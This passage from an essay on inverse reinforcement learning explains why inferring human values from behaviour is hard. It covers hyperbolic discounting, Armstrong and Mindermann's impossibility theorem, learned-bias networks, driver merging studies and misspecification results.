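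The book's version adds a small penalty for waiting and compares two methods on an agent that leaves its work to the last minute. With two days to go, the method that assumes consistent preferences infers that the agent doesn't care enough to do the work, and gives a last-minute effort a probability of 0.005. The method that allows for Naive discounting gives it about 0.2. When the agent does do the work, the first method infers that the agent values the reward highly after all but is extremely erratic. The second raises its estimate of the reward and hardly changes its estimate of how erratic the agent is. The demonstration is persuasive, although the delays come from a script that the writers consider typical of people, not from records of anyone's behaviour.

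More data helps only up to a point. Suppose one lunch gives 10 points of benefit one step after the agent orders it, and another gives 5 points at once. With k = 1, both are worth 5 points when the agent orders, so it chooses a donut worth 6 over either. An observer who sees only that choice can't tell the two lunches apart, even though the first would beat the donut without discounting and the second would not. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. In nearly every environment where each episode has to end, unlimited data from a hyperbolic agent is not enough to determine which policy would be best for an agent that did not discount, even if the observer knows exactly how the hyperbolic agent discounts.

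Their proof allows a reward at any step of any path. Evans and colleagues assume that the reward depends on where the agent eats, and they watch it choose from different distances, which helps. One step before the counter, the two lunches are worth 3.33 and 2.5, so choices made there could separate them. Part of the method's success comes from those restrictions, just as the five-by-five grid suited a method biased toward sparse rewards.

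### People as the standard

Evans and colleagues compared their method's conclusions with those of human judges. They could also have planted utilities in many simulated agents and counted how often the method recovered them, but they report no such score. They assume that people are experts at working out what others want, at least in simple and familiar situations. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* supports this assumption with research on children, who understand by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own.

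In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had already seen the agent go to the cafe twice, and they knew it had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as a wish for variety.

The judges in the second experiment knew nothing about the agent's preferences or information, and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. Evans and colleagues sorted these into categories that matched parts of the model, and the method's three leading explanations for each walk were the same as the judges'. Temptation was no longer at the top, as judges more often suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop or liked the farther one better. The method also ranked such explanations above temptation,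 because temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

This is the most impressive of the three results because the method reproduced the full range of the judges' explanations, including their reluctance to conclude that an unfamiliar agent was weak-willed after seeing it take only one walk.

The third experiment provides weaker evidence. Fifty people saw the three walks that had led to the figure of 0.59, and 54 per cent of them inferred that the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each person gave a single yes-or-no answer, the vote was 27 to 23 and the usual 95 per cent margin would be about 14 points.

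The result is evidence against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the favourite, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts. But judges who were guessing would have produced much the same vote, so it doesn't show that people infer a preference for the cafe despite the more frequent choice of donuts. The figure of 54 per cent of judges also isn't really comparable with a probability of 0.59. If every judge had been 59 per cent sure of the cafe and had named the likelier option, the vote would have been unanimous.

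Recovering an agent's planted values, even perfectly, doesn't show that a method works on people, because a designer can plant any planner, including one that resembles no human being. Agreement with human judges can provide some of that missing evidence. When judges who have never heard of hyperbolic discounting look at Alice's walk and write about temptation, their explanations are some evidence that the model describes a flaw people recognize in one another.

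But human judges may all make the same mistake. If most people are too quick to blame temptation, a method that copies them will repeat the error and still score well against their answers. A planted utility of 10 for the cafe doesn't depend on what the judges think. Judges are also limited by what the experimenter shows them. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) reports that choices reveal the direction of a preference but little about its strength, which people can infer from how fast someone decides. Judges who see only Alice's path on a grid can't tell whether she hesitated at the door.

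The two standards would work well together. An experimenter could simulate a few hundred Alices with known utilities, show their walks to both the judges and the method, and score both against those utilities. This would at least show how accurate the judges are when the agent really is a hyperbolic discounter.

Evans and colleagues end by naming their priorities for further work, which are more realistic settings and alternatives to human inferences as the standard for evaluating algorithms. In the long term, they want to help people in areas where values are complex and choices may be far from the best. Those are also the areas where there is least reason to trust a panel of judges.

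### Is removing a bias idealization?

In their conference slides, Evans and colleagues write that a successful method could help people overcome their biases. In Alice's case, it would presumably guide her past the donut shop to the cafe, because without discounting the cafe's 10 exceeds the donut shop's 6. That looks much like giving her what she would want under better conditions.

Within the model, the correction isn't idealization, because it changes only the planner and leaves Alice's utilities unchanged. Correcting a false belief like Fred's isn't idealization either, since his utilities also stay the same. Evans's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, discusses this as a distinction between actual and informed preferences. A tester can plant the right answer because it is just U.

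However, this depends on where the designer puts the discounting. Evans and colleagues assign the factor 1/(1+kd) to the planner and treat undiscounted utility as what the agent really values. Another designer could make the discounting part of Alice's values, so that she simply cares more about pleasures that are close at hand. This Alice would walk exactly the same way, and at the door of the donut shop she would be getting what she wants. (That behaviour alone can't decide between such descriptions is a general result, with a proof of its own.)

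Other researchers divide things differently. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, as in procrastination. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) explains temptation by two systems that coexist within a person, so the agent's true goals have to be sought somewhere other than in an undiscounted sum. *What are biases, anyway?* reports that there are many ways to build toy agents with preferences and biases, none of which seems universal.

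The best support for Evans and colleagues' choice comes from people who act to guard themselves against temptation. Some pay a personal trainer to force them out of bed at six in the morning. Similarly, Beth takes a longer route to avoid the donuts, and the smoker throws away his cigarettes. In such cases the designer can claim to be following the agent's own view of which desire is the temptation.

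If the cafe is worth 8 to Alice instead of 10, she never changes her mind. The donut's discounted value is higher from the start, at 1.5 against 1.33, and stays higher all the way to the door. Her undiscounted utilities still favour the cafe by 8 to 6, so a system that acted on them would overrule a preference she holds throughout her walk.

Alice would choose the cafe only if the donut shop were more than five steps away. The undiscounted ranking is the one she would give when far from both. There may be good reasons to trust that ranking over the one she would give at the door, but they depend on judging which conditions are good for choosing, and idealization requires the same kind of judgment. Alice's case is much easier to test because her ranking from a distance can be calculated from numbers the designer wrote down, without her having to learn anything or think anything over.

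The smoker is harder to fit into this scheme. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* considers whether, each time he lights up, he might just briefly and falsely believe that smoking is worth it. It answers that nothing he observes could cause such a belief, because his cravings change what he wants without giving him evidence about the world. If so, his values are different during a craving, and a model with one fixed set of utilities has to pick the calm smoker's values over the craving smoker's before inference begins.

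## One behaviour produced by opposite values

Alice's walk is the same whether we count her discounting as a flaw in her planning or as part of her values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any values if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent plans.

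They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A decomposition of an observed policy π is a pair (p, R) such that

$$p(R) = \pi$$

They also make the observer's job as easy as they can by assuming the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. Further watching would add nothing, so the only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

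Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Nothing in the agent's behaviour rules out a planner that ignores its reward function, though such a system hardly counts as a planner. Planners that do use their reward functions can also produce the same behaviour from opposite values.

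### Three tea drinkers

Suppose a designer writes three small programs that choose between tea and coffee every afternoon.

| Agent | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the drink with the highest reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always picks tea |
| Tea hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the drink with the lowest reward |

All three agents choose tea every time. The designer set their values and so knows that one likes tea, one has no preferences and one dislikes tea. Nobody else can find this out from their choices.

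An observer cannot rely on new situations to expose the tea hater, because the designer can always extend the three programs so that they agree. Suppose the observer offers 80p to anyone who takes coffee. The tea lover values tea at 0.6 and coffee at one point for every pound that comes with it, so it takes the coffee. The tea hater has the signs reversed, with −0.6 for tea and −0.8 for coffee, and picks the lower number, so it takes the coffee too. The creature of habit has a rule to take tea when the offer is below 60p and coffee otherwise, so it also takes the coffee.

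Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three such agents for any policy. The first, like the tea lover, gets a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The second, like the tea hater, has the opposite rewards and the opposite planner. The third, like the creature of habit, has no rewards at all. Some ambiguity remains even when the planner is known to be perfect, but after enough worlds the remaining reward functions are equivalent, so the same actions are best under all of them. When the planner is unknown, the actions that are best under one remaining reward function can be the worst under another.

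An assistant that serves these agents therefore risks serving the wrong drink. Suppose rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the assistant always serves tea, the agent may value tea at −1 and coffee at 1, and the assistant then loses 2 points a day compared with serving coffee, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin each afternoon reduces the expected daily loss to at most 1 point, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. For any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the worst possible loss.

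*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which cites Armstrong and Mindermann, proves a similar limit for error rates. Suppose two worlds produce the same record, but the right action is to serve tea in one and coffee in the other. Any procedure that sees only the record will serve tea with the same probability in both worlds. If that probability is 0.7, the procedure is wrong 70 per cent of the time in the coffee world. The error rate in the worse world can't fall below a half, and a longer record of the same kind doesn't help. According to the paper, this limit depends on the records being identical, and it does not make learning a person's preferences impossible.

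### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Theorems of this kind, which show that no method can succeed without assumptions, are called no-free-lunch theorems. Scientists usually get around them by preferring simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but people choose the line. The tea-hater explanation looks like one of the needlessly complicated curves, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out.

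Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why this fails. (In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2018), one reviewer thought the no-free-lunch part added little to Everitt's theorem and advised them to emphasize this one.) They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. The tea hater's program is only two minus signs longer than the tea lover's. Any decomposition, including the correct one, can be changed in the same way. Reversing every reward and pairing the result with a planner that reverses it back leaves the behaviour unchanged.

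The length of a program depends on its language. An invented language could use the single character 0 for the correct decomposition and require millions of characters for every other one. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, but that length can be arbitrarily large. The proof therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, which Armstrong and Mindermann define using a few basic operations: running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, wrapping a policy in a planner that always returns it, building the reward function that gives 1 for following a policy, and reversing signs. A language is c-reasonable if converting any decomposition into one of the three tea-drinker types, or into its own opposite, lengthens the shortest program by at most c. It counts as reasonable if c seems intuitively low.

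The proof starts from the simplest decomposition that fits the policy. Adding instructions that run its planner, wrap the resulting policy as a fixed habit and set all rewards to zero gives a program for the creature of habit that is at most c bits longer than the shortest possible. Similar instructions produce the tea lover and the tea hater. If the simplest decomposition takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 200, each of the three programs takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

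Other measures of complexity do little better. Counting running time would penalize the tea lover's program, which has to run the whole policy for every drink on the menu to see whether the policy would choose it. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this measure doesn't penalize the creature of habit, and they sketch a planner that recognizes a reward function like the tea lover's and runs the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone, or of the planner alone, also fails, because each of the three has at least one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not an agent that acts from habit in some states and from greed in the rest.

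### The part that is only argued

These results do not show whether the decomposition people would call correct is also among the simplest. If it were the shortest of all, a strict preference for simplicity would select it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably longer than the three degenerate ones, but they give only informal arguments for this.

One argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full decomposition would have to specify the size of every such bias in every situation. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a bias. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who heard an argument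 about a famous puzzle of rational choice sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational. A third is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

This does not settle the matter, because the correct decomposition can be very complex and still be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, which is also complex. For example, a list of a chess program's moves in every possible position would be far too long to write down, but a rule for scoring positions and a procedure for searching ahead can generate them all in a few thousand lines of code. The shortest description of the program's moves may well include its real scoring rule.

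In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a post from March 2021, Armstrong restates his case. He argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else. The chess program is a problem for this version too. A reader learns more from its scoring rule and search procedure than from the list of moves, yet the rule and procedure take up far less space. In the discussion, Armstrong adds that "humans are always fully rational" gives a strictly simpler explanation of behaviour than any account with biases. The proof shows only that this explanation is at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

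Small differences in program length could also matter. A common way to convert simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit, which makes a program 20 bits longer about a million times less likely. If the chess program's real decomposition is 20 bits shorter than its rivals, this method identifies it with near certainty. But nobody knows whether human brains contain anything as tidy as a scoring rule, and a 20-bit lead may disappear in another reasonable language.

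For the opposite reward function, the proof alone is enough to cause trouble, so the conjecture matters least there. Engineers often describe a machine's goal as a quantity to be minimised. If the shortest program for a man's behaviour describes him as minimising pain, and an assistant reads the quantity in that program as his reward, it will conclude that he wants pain. Whether it takes a few bits fewer to describe him as minimising pain or as maximising its negative depends on the conventions of the language, not on what he wants.

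Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. A theory of the universe consists of laws and a starting state, and it too has degenerate versions, such as an empty starting state and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists trust simple theories all the same. Armstrong replies in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that physicists don't need to care which of these theories is true. If angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, the angel theory and general relativity always give the same forecasts, and an engineer can use either. Forecasts for the tea lover and the tea hater are also the same, but anyone who wants to do them a favour has to know which is which. This seems right, and it shows why inferring values is harder than predicting behaviour, even with unlimited data.

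### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation alone. For example, one could assume that people do not spend years choosing what they like least. That excludes the tea hater, and hardly anyone would dispute it, but it isn't something the observer saw.

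In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong suggests other assumptions: that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that red faces and shouting indicate anger, and that a particular behaviour shows a bias. The Boltzmann rule is also such an assumption when a method uses it to separate mistakes from values, and so is Evans and colleagues' decision to put Alice's discounting in her planner. Rawat and Rust describe how economists and IRL researchers choose different assumptions because they have different goals. Sometimes the reward is easy to guess. A player serving in a match presumably wants to win the game, so a researcher can take that as given and infer what the player believes.

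A commenter on *reward learning summary*, a post that sums up this line of work, suggested a single general assumption for choosing between planners. Each planner is scored by the reward it would earn on average if its reward function were picked at random, with simple functions more likely. Suppose tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, or the reverse, with equal probability. The tea lover's planner then averages 1, the creature of habit's 0.5 and the tea hater's 0, so a method that favours high scores will select the tea lover. It will also infer that the smoker enjoys every cigarette and has no regrets, because a planner that always maximises its reward scores highest. The proposal may well escape the theorem, but it does so by bringing back the assumption of rationality that made systematic mistakes a problem in the first place.

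People read one another fairly well, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem. They say it applies to human observers too, so people who agree about someone's wishes must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They illustrate this with a poker player who holds a full house. Only four tens can beat her, and her opponent has been betting confidently. If she calls, she may want money and trust the odds, or she may be in love with him, read his confidence as proof of the four tens, and want to flatter him by losing.

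In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong concedes that friends could soon tell whether Alice loves her opponent or wants money by seeing how she responds to his flirting or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But they would be relying on a model of how people in love behave. An agent could logically love him and still act exactly like a money-maximizer in every situation, though nobody would recognize it as human. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and proposes to extract the assumptions people already use and give them to the machine.

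A critic in the discussion objects that those assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences, because the same theorem applies to a machine that tries to infer them from human behaviour. Armstrong agrees that it is no easier, but doesn't think either task is insoluble. His position is stronger in practice, because researchers can write some of the assumptions down. It is less clear that they can specify enough of them, or that the shared ones are true.

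### Looking inside the agent

The theorem concerns policies, but an investigator may have other evidence too. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for the poker player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can tell which one describes a player who wants to win.

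This works because the variables have helpful names. Suppose an investigator opens the tea hater's program and finds −1 beside tea, 0 beside coffee and an instruction to choose the lower number. If the numbers measure how much the program likes each drink, it dislikes tea and picks it anyway. If they measure how much it dislikes each drink, it prefers tea and the choice is sensible. The code is identical either way. The designer is certain that this agent hates tea only because of a decision to treat the numbers as rewards.

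Armstrong makes the general point in *Learning human preferences* that knowing an agent's entire internal structure, every part and every connection, does not settle which part to label "preferences". One could reduce the "beliefs" and "preferences" to wires that pass information along and call everything else the "action selector", which gives the creature of habit again. In *how an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* (January 2022), he imagines an alien who decides that people reveal their true wishes only in public and when gripped by strong emotion. She therefore disbelieves anyone who calmly takes her aside to correct her.

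One reader of that post objected that he knew his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain them. Armstrong answered that someone would still have to specify where in the brain to look and how to interpret what is there. The reader came to agree that his example only pushed the problem back a step. Even so, internal evidence helps a good deal. Armstrong expects that access to the brain would reduce how many labels an investigator has to supply. If the brain activity that accompanies drinking a cup of tea closely resembled the activity that accompanies pain, few people would insist that the drinker was enjoying it. That judgment would still depend on the assumption that people dislike pain, but this is much safer than most of the assumptions in use.

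### What a passed test shows

Suppose a tester plants the tea lover, the creature of habit and the tea hater equally often, and gives a method only a record of what each one drinks. All three produce the same record, so the method's answer can't depend on which agent produced it, and on average it will be right at most a third of the time. A method that assumes agents choose what they value most will be right a third of the time on this mix, but 100 per cent of the time if the tester plants only tea lovers, even though the method and the record are the same.

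The planted answer is therefore information that the designer adds to the behaviour, and passing the test shows that the method's assumptions match the designer's choice. Evans and colleagues' method infers that Alice wants the cafe, which is correct if the designer put her discounting in the planner. If the designer had instead made nearness part of her values, the same answer would be wrong.

Passing the test still shows that the method can find the planted reward function when its assumptions hold, which limited data or a poor search could easily have prevented. Testers also have good reason to leave out tea haters, since they know of no people like that. But that reason rests on their opinion of people, which the test can't confirm.

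Some of those opinions can be checked against human behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports observable differences between human data and data generated under the standard assumptions, so a tester can reject a planner that doesn't behave like a person. A richer planner, perhaps one learned from data, could remove those differences, and two designers could then agree on everything a person will do but still disagree about which values to plant.

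## Simulated agents with unknown biases, and real drivers

Evans and colleagues could infer Alice's taste for the cafe because their method's list of possible flaws included hyperbolic discounting. Nobody has a complete list of people's flaws. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the computer scientist Rohin Shah, says that a programmer could write in exactly how people fall short of their goals, "except that we don't know that either." Shah and his co-workers tried to do without such a list by training a neural network to learn both an agent's flaws and its values from its behaviour.

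*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because she underestimated the work. A method that allows only for random mistakes can't distinguish her from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias is no safer. If the method explains her late nights by hyperbolic discounting, it may conclude that she enjoys them, and an assistant might then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

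### Twelve agents in a grid

Shah and colleagues generated random 14 by 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carry a reward or penalty. Agents sometimes slip sideways when they move. The researchers planted five biases by altering the standard calculation of long-run value. Two of the biased agents are the Naive and Sophisticated discounters that Alice and Beth represent. A myopic agent plans only a few steps ahead, so it settles for a nearby reward when a larger one lies beyond its planning range. An overconfident agent overestimates the probability of the most likely outcome of each move, so it takes shortcuts beside heavily penalized squares. An underconfident agent underestimates that probability and takes long detours. They also included an unbiased agent and a Boltzmann version of each of the six, for a total of twelve agents.

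The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a probability for each action. Its layers imitate ten rounds of value iteration, a standard planning procedure that repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. Training changes the numbers inside the network, so it can come to represent many ways of planning. Shah and colleagues look for the planner and the rewards that together best match the observed behaviour:

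$$\min_{\theta,\,R}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(W, R),\, \Pi_D\big)$$

W stands for the maps, R for the rewards, Π_D for the agent's policies and f_θ for the network with adjustable numbers θ. The function 𝓛 measures the mismatch. One can also hold the rewards fixed and adjust only the planner, or hold the planner fixed and adjust only the rewards.

Behaviour alone can't separate a planner from its rewards, so they assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar grids. This still allows for an agent that has reversed rewards and seeks the lowest score, so they tried two further assumptions, one at a time.

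The first assumption is that some rewards are known. The network learns the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then infers the rewards of 1,000 others with that planner held fixed. The second assumption is that the agent is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then receives 8,000 policies of the biased agent, without rewards, and adjusts the planner and rewards together from that starting point. As baselines, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then kept it fixed.

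They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the planted reward the resulting plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For the last column below, they replaced the network with an almost exact version of value iteration that assumes the agent is optimal.

| Agent | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Some rewards known | Agent close to optimal | Exact planner |
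|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Unbiased, noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
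| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Myopic, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, both learning methods beat both baselines. But their large lead over the optimal assumption comes from the noisy agents, and noise is the only flaw that ordinary IRL already handles. Without noise, assuming that a biased agent is optimal works about as well as learning its bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent usually reaches the best square in the end, and an observer who knows where that square is knows most of what matters. The best evidence for learning a bias comes from the two noisy discounters, where the method with some known rewards scores above 98 and the Boltzmann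 baseline scores in the seventies. The method without known rewards does no better than the baseline on these agents.

The exact planner beats both learning methods on every noiseless agent, including the five whose biases it ignores. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from planning with an approximate network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is too pessimistic for the noisy agents, because the exact planner does far worse than the learning methods on most of them. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise, which would have been the fairest baseline.

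### Good predictions from a worthless reward

Shah and colleagues also ran the second method without assuming known rewards or a nearly optimal agent. The rewards it inferred were about as useful for planning as no information, earning an average of 2.6 per cent of the maximum when the network adjusted the planner and rewards together, and −3.9 per cent when it alternated between them.

Yet the version that scored 2.6 predicted behaviour best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the unbiased agent's actions, against 62 and 64 per cent for the two methods that had recovered useful rewards. Training had only required the planner and the rewards to fit each other, so the network had presumably come to use the reward numbers to encode where the agent would go, without higher numbers meaning better squares.

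With real people, a tester has no planted rewards to check against and must choose between these methods by their predictions. Here, that would have meant choosing the method whose rewards were useless.

### Merging into traffic

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) tested one method on both simulated agents and real drivers. When two drivers want the same gap, each has to guess what the other will do. The method assumes that they reason to different depths. A level-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object. A level-1 driver responds as if the other driver were at level 0, a level-2 driver as if the other were at level 1, and so on. Above level 0, drivers choose by the Boltzmann rule. The method starts with equal probabilities for every level, updates them by Bayes' rule as the drivers act, and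 looks for the reward weights that make all the recorded actions most probable.

Tian and colleagues ran their simulated tests in two worlds. One is a Pac-Man game in which a ghost hunts an agent that collects dots. The other is a two-lane road on which one car has to merge in front of or behind another. The features in the drivers' rewards are progress, comfort and safety. Tian and colleagues tuned the weights by hand until the agents behaved reasonably, gave the agents various reasoning levels, and generated 30 interactions in each world.

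They then compared the learned weights with the planted ones, and both the values and their rank order correlated strongly. This is a fairly easy test, because each agent has only three weights and the features are supplied. They also ran two rival methods, one that assumes everybody reasons one level deep and another that assigns the roles of leader and follower in advance.

Tian and colleagues remark that the comparison with these rival methods "mainly serves as a sanity check", because the simulated agents reason the way their method assumes. The test is circular because the same model generates and interprets the behaviour. The method's success shows that it would work on drivers who reason in levels, but does not show whether any real driver does.

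The researchers therefore used recordings of a real forced merge, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. They still had three scores available.

| Score on real drivers | Tian and colleagues' method | Everyone one level deep | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the recorded driving | Highest | Lower | Lower |
| Average distance from the real trajectories | 10.86 | 17.38 | 24.02 |
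| Correct decisions to yield or not | 93% | 73% | 60% |

The percentages match 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15. Nobody knew the drivers' true weights, so the inferred weights could no longer be correlated with them, which had been the only direct test of the inferred values. Nobody could check the inferred reasoning levels either.

Instead, Tian and colleagues checked whether the weights made sense. Using their method, they inferred that the merging driver balances progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with right of way cares mostly about progress and comfort. This fits their experience that drivers with right of way leave safety to others. For the same recordings, the method that assumes everyone reasons one level deep gave weights that lean towards safety and comfort for both drivers.

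Better predictions count in favour of the first account. Tian and colleagues' planner has a rigid structure, which leaves it far less freedom than Shah and colleagues' network to encode rewards in an arbitrary way. Its predictions are therefore better evidence about its rewards. But a driver who looks careless about safety might just be sure that the other car will brake. The method would have to infer his expectations correctly to distinguish him from a driver who doesn't care about safety.

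The method assumes that a driver's level stays constant, as the simulated drivers' levels did. In the recorded traffic, though, Tian and colleagues noticed what looked like a short struggle at the start of some merges, with each driver trying to out-think the other.

### When the assumed agent is the wrong one

This is a small case of misspecification. In a 2017 post on the subject, Steinhardt and Evans describe how ordinary gaps in an observer's knowledge can lead the observer to infer strange values. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a method that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she likes walking. Another person keeps forgetting his passwords, and a method that doesn't model forgetting may infer that he likes resetting them. When a pilot hits back by reflex at an attacker, anyone who classifies the blow as a choice is already treating it as evidence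 about his values.

A method can make errors of this kind and still predict well. Suppose a woman spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A method that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A method that infers her goal could get all 100 right, but if it mispredicts two days, it scores lower than the method that got her values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what she does on the last day. But a tester needs some idea of her goal to choose those predictions.

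How wrong may the assumed model be before the inferred values go wrong too? Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer for unlimited data. Let g be the way the agent really turns rewards into behaviour, and f the way the method assumes. If the true reward is R*, the method settles on some reward R_H for which

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The method tolerates the false assumption if R_H is always equivalent to R*, which can mean that both have the same best policies or, more strictly, that both rank all policies alike. Provided f causes no trouble when it is correct, Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when

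$$g = f \circ t$$

for some t that changes rewards only in harmless ways. The real agent must behave just as the assumed agent would if somebody had, say, multiplied its rewards by three.

A method can assume the wrong value of β and still pass this test. The commuter at β = 3, for example, boards the packed train on 95 mornings in 100. A method that assumes β = 1 will infer that boarding is worth about three points more to her than waiting, when the true gap is one. The inferred rewards are all three times too large, but the best policy is the same.

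As *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes one of the results, a method that assumes Boltzmann-rationality finds the best policies only for agents that take their best action more often than any other. Such agents can make any mistake, provided it isn't their most common choice. Alice stops for the donut nearly every time she passes the shop, so if she values the cafe more, the method will infer her values incorrectly, however many walks it is given.

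With limited data, even a wrong β can lead the method to infer the wrong reward. If the method assumes β = 10, one morning of waiting has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the commuter's true reward, which may be enough to make the method favor another candidate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports from simulations and a user study that overestimating people's rationality can severely harm reward learning. Estimating β from human data helped, even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann rule doesn't describe.

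The 2022 theorems treat an inferred reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error with a STARC distance and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Suppose a nearly indifferent commuter boards on 505 mornings out of 1,000. At β = 1, the method infers that boarding is worth 0.02 points more. If some small habit lowers the number to 495, the method infers the opposite preference. STARC distances ignore scale, so this counts as the largest possible error, although acting on it would lose her only 0.02 points a morning. The result is therefore more worrying if the goal is to learn what she prefers than if it is only to save her trouble.

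Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct tiny biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Better models of people would then reliably give better estimates of their values. Skalse and Abate object that the proof needs a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that many of the results depend on a technical condition nobody has shown to hold in typical cases. A newer guarantee, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers people who are slightly mistaken about the objective or more random than the method assumes. It requires that a reward close to the true one explains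 their behaviour in every environment, a condition that would be hard to meet for a person with Alice's habits.

### Planting agents that the method does not assume

A tester can measure the harm from a false assumption by simulating agents that violate it. For example, Shah and colleagues took a network trained on optimal agents and tested it on the behaviour of noisy ones.

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) applied this to the assumption that people's behaviour stays the same over time. They put agents in a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewards, and gave the method 25 candidate reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. Some agents followed a fixed Boltzmann policy, while others started without knowing the value of each move and learned it from experience.

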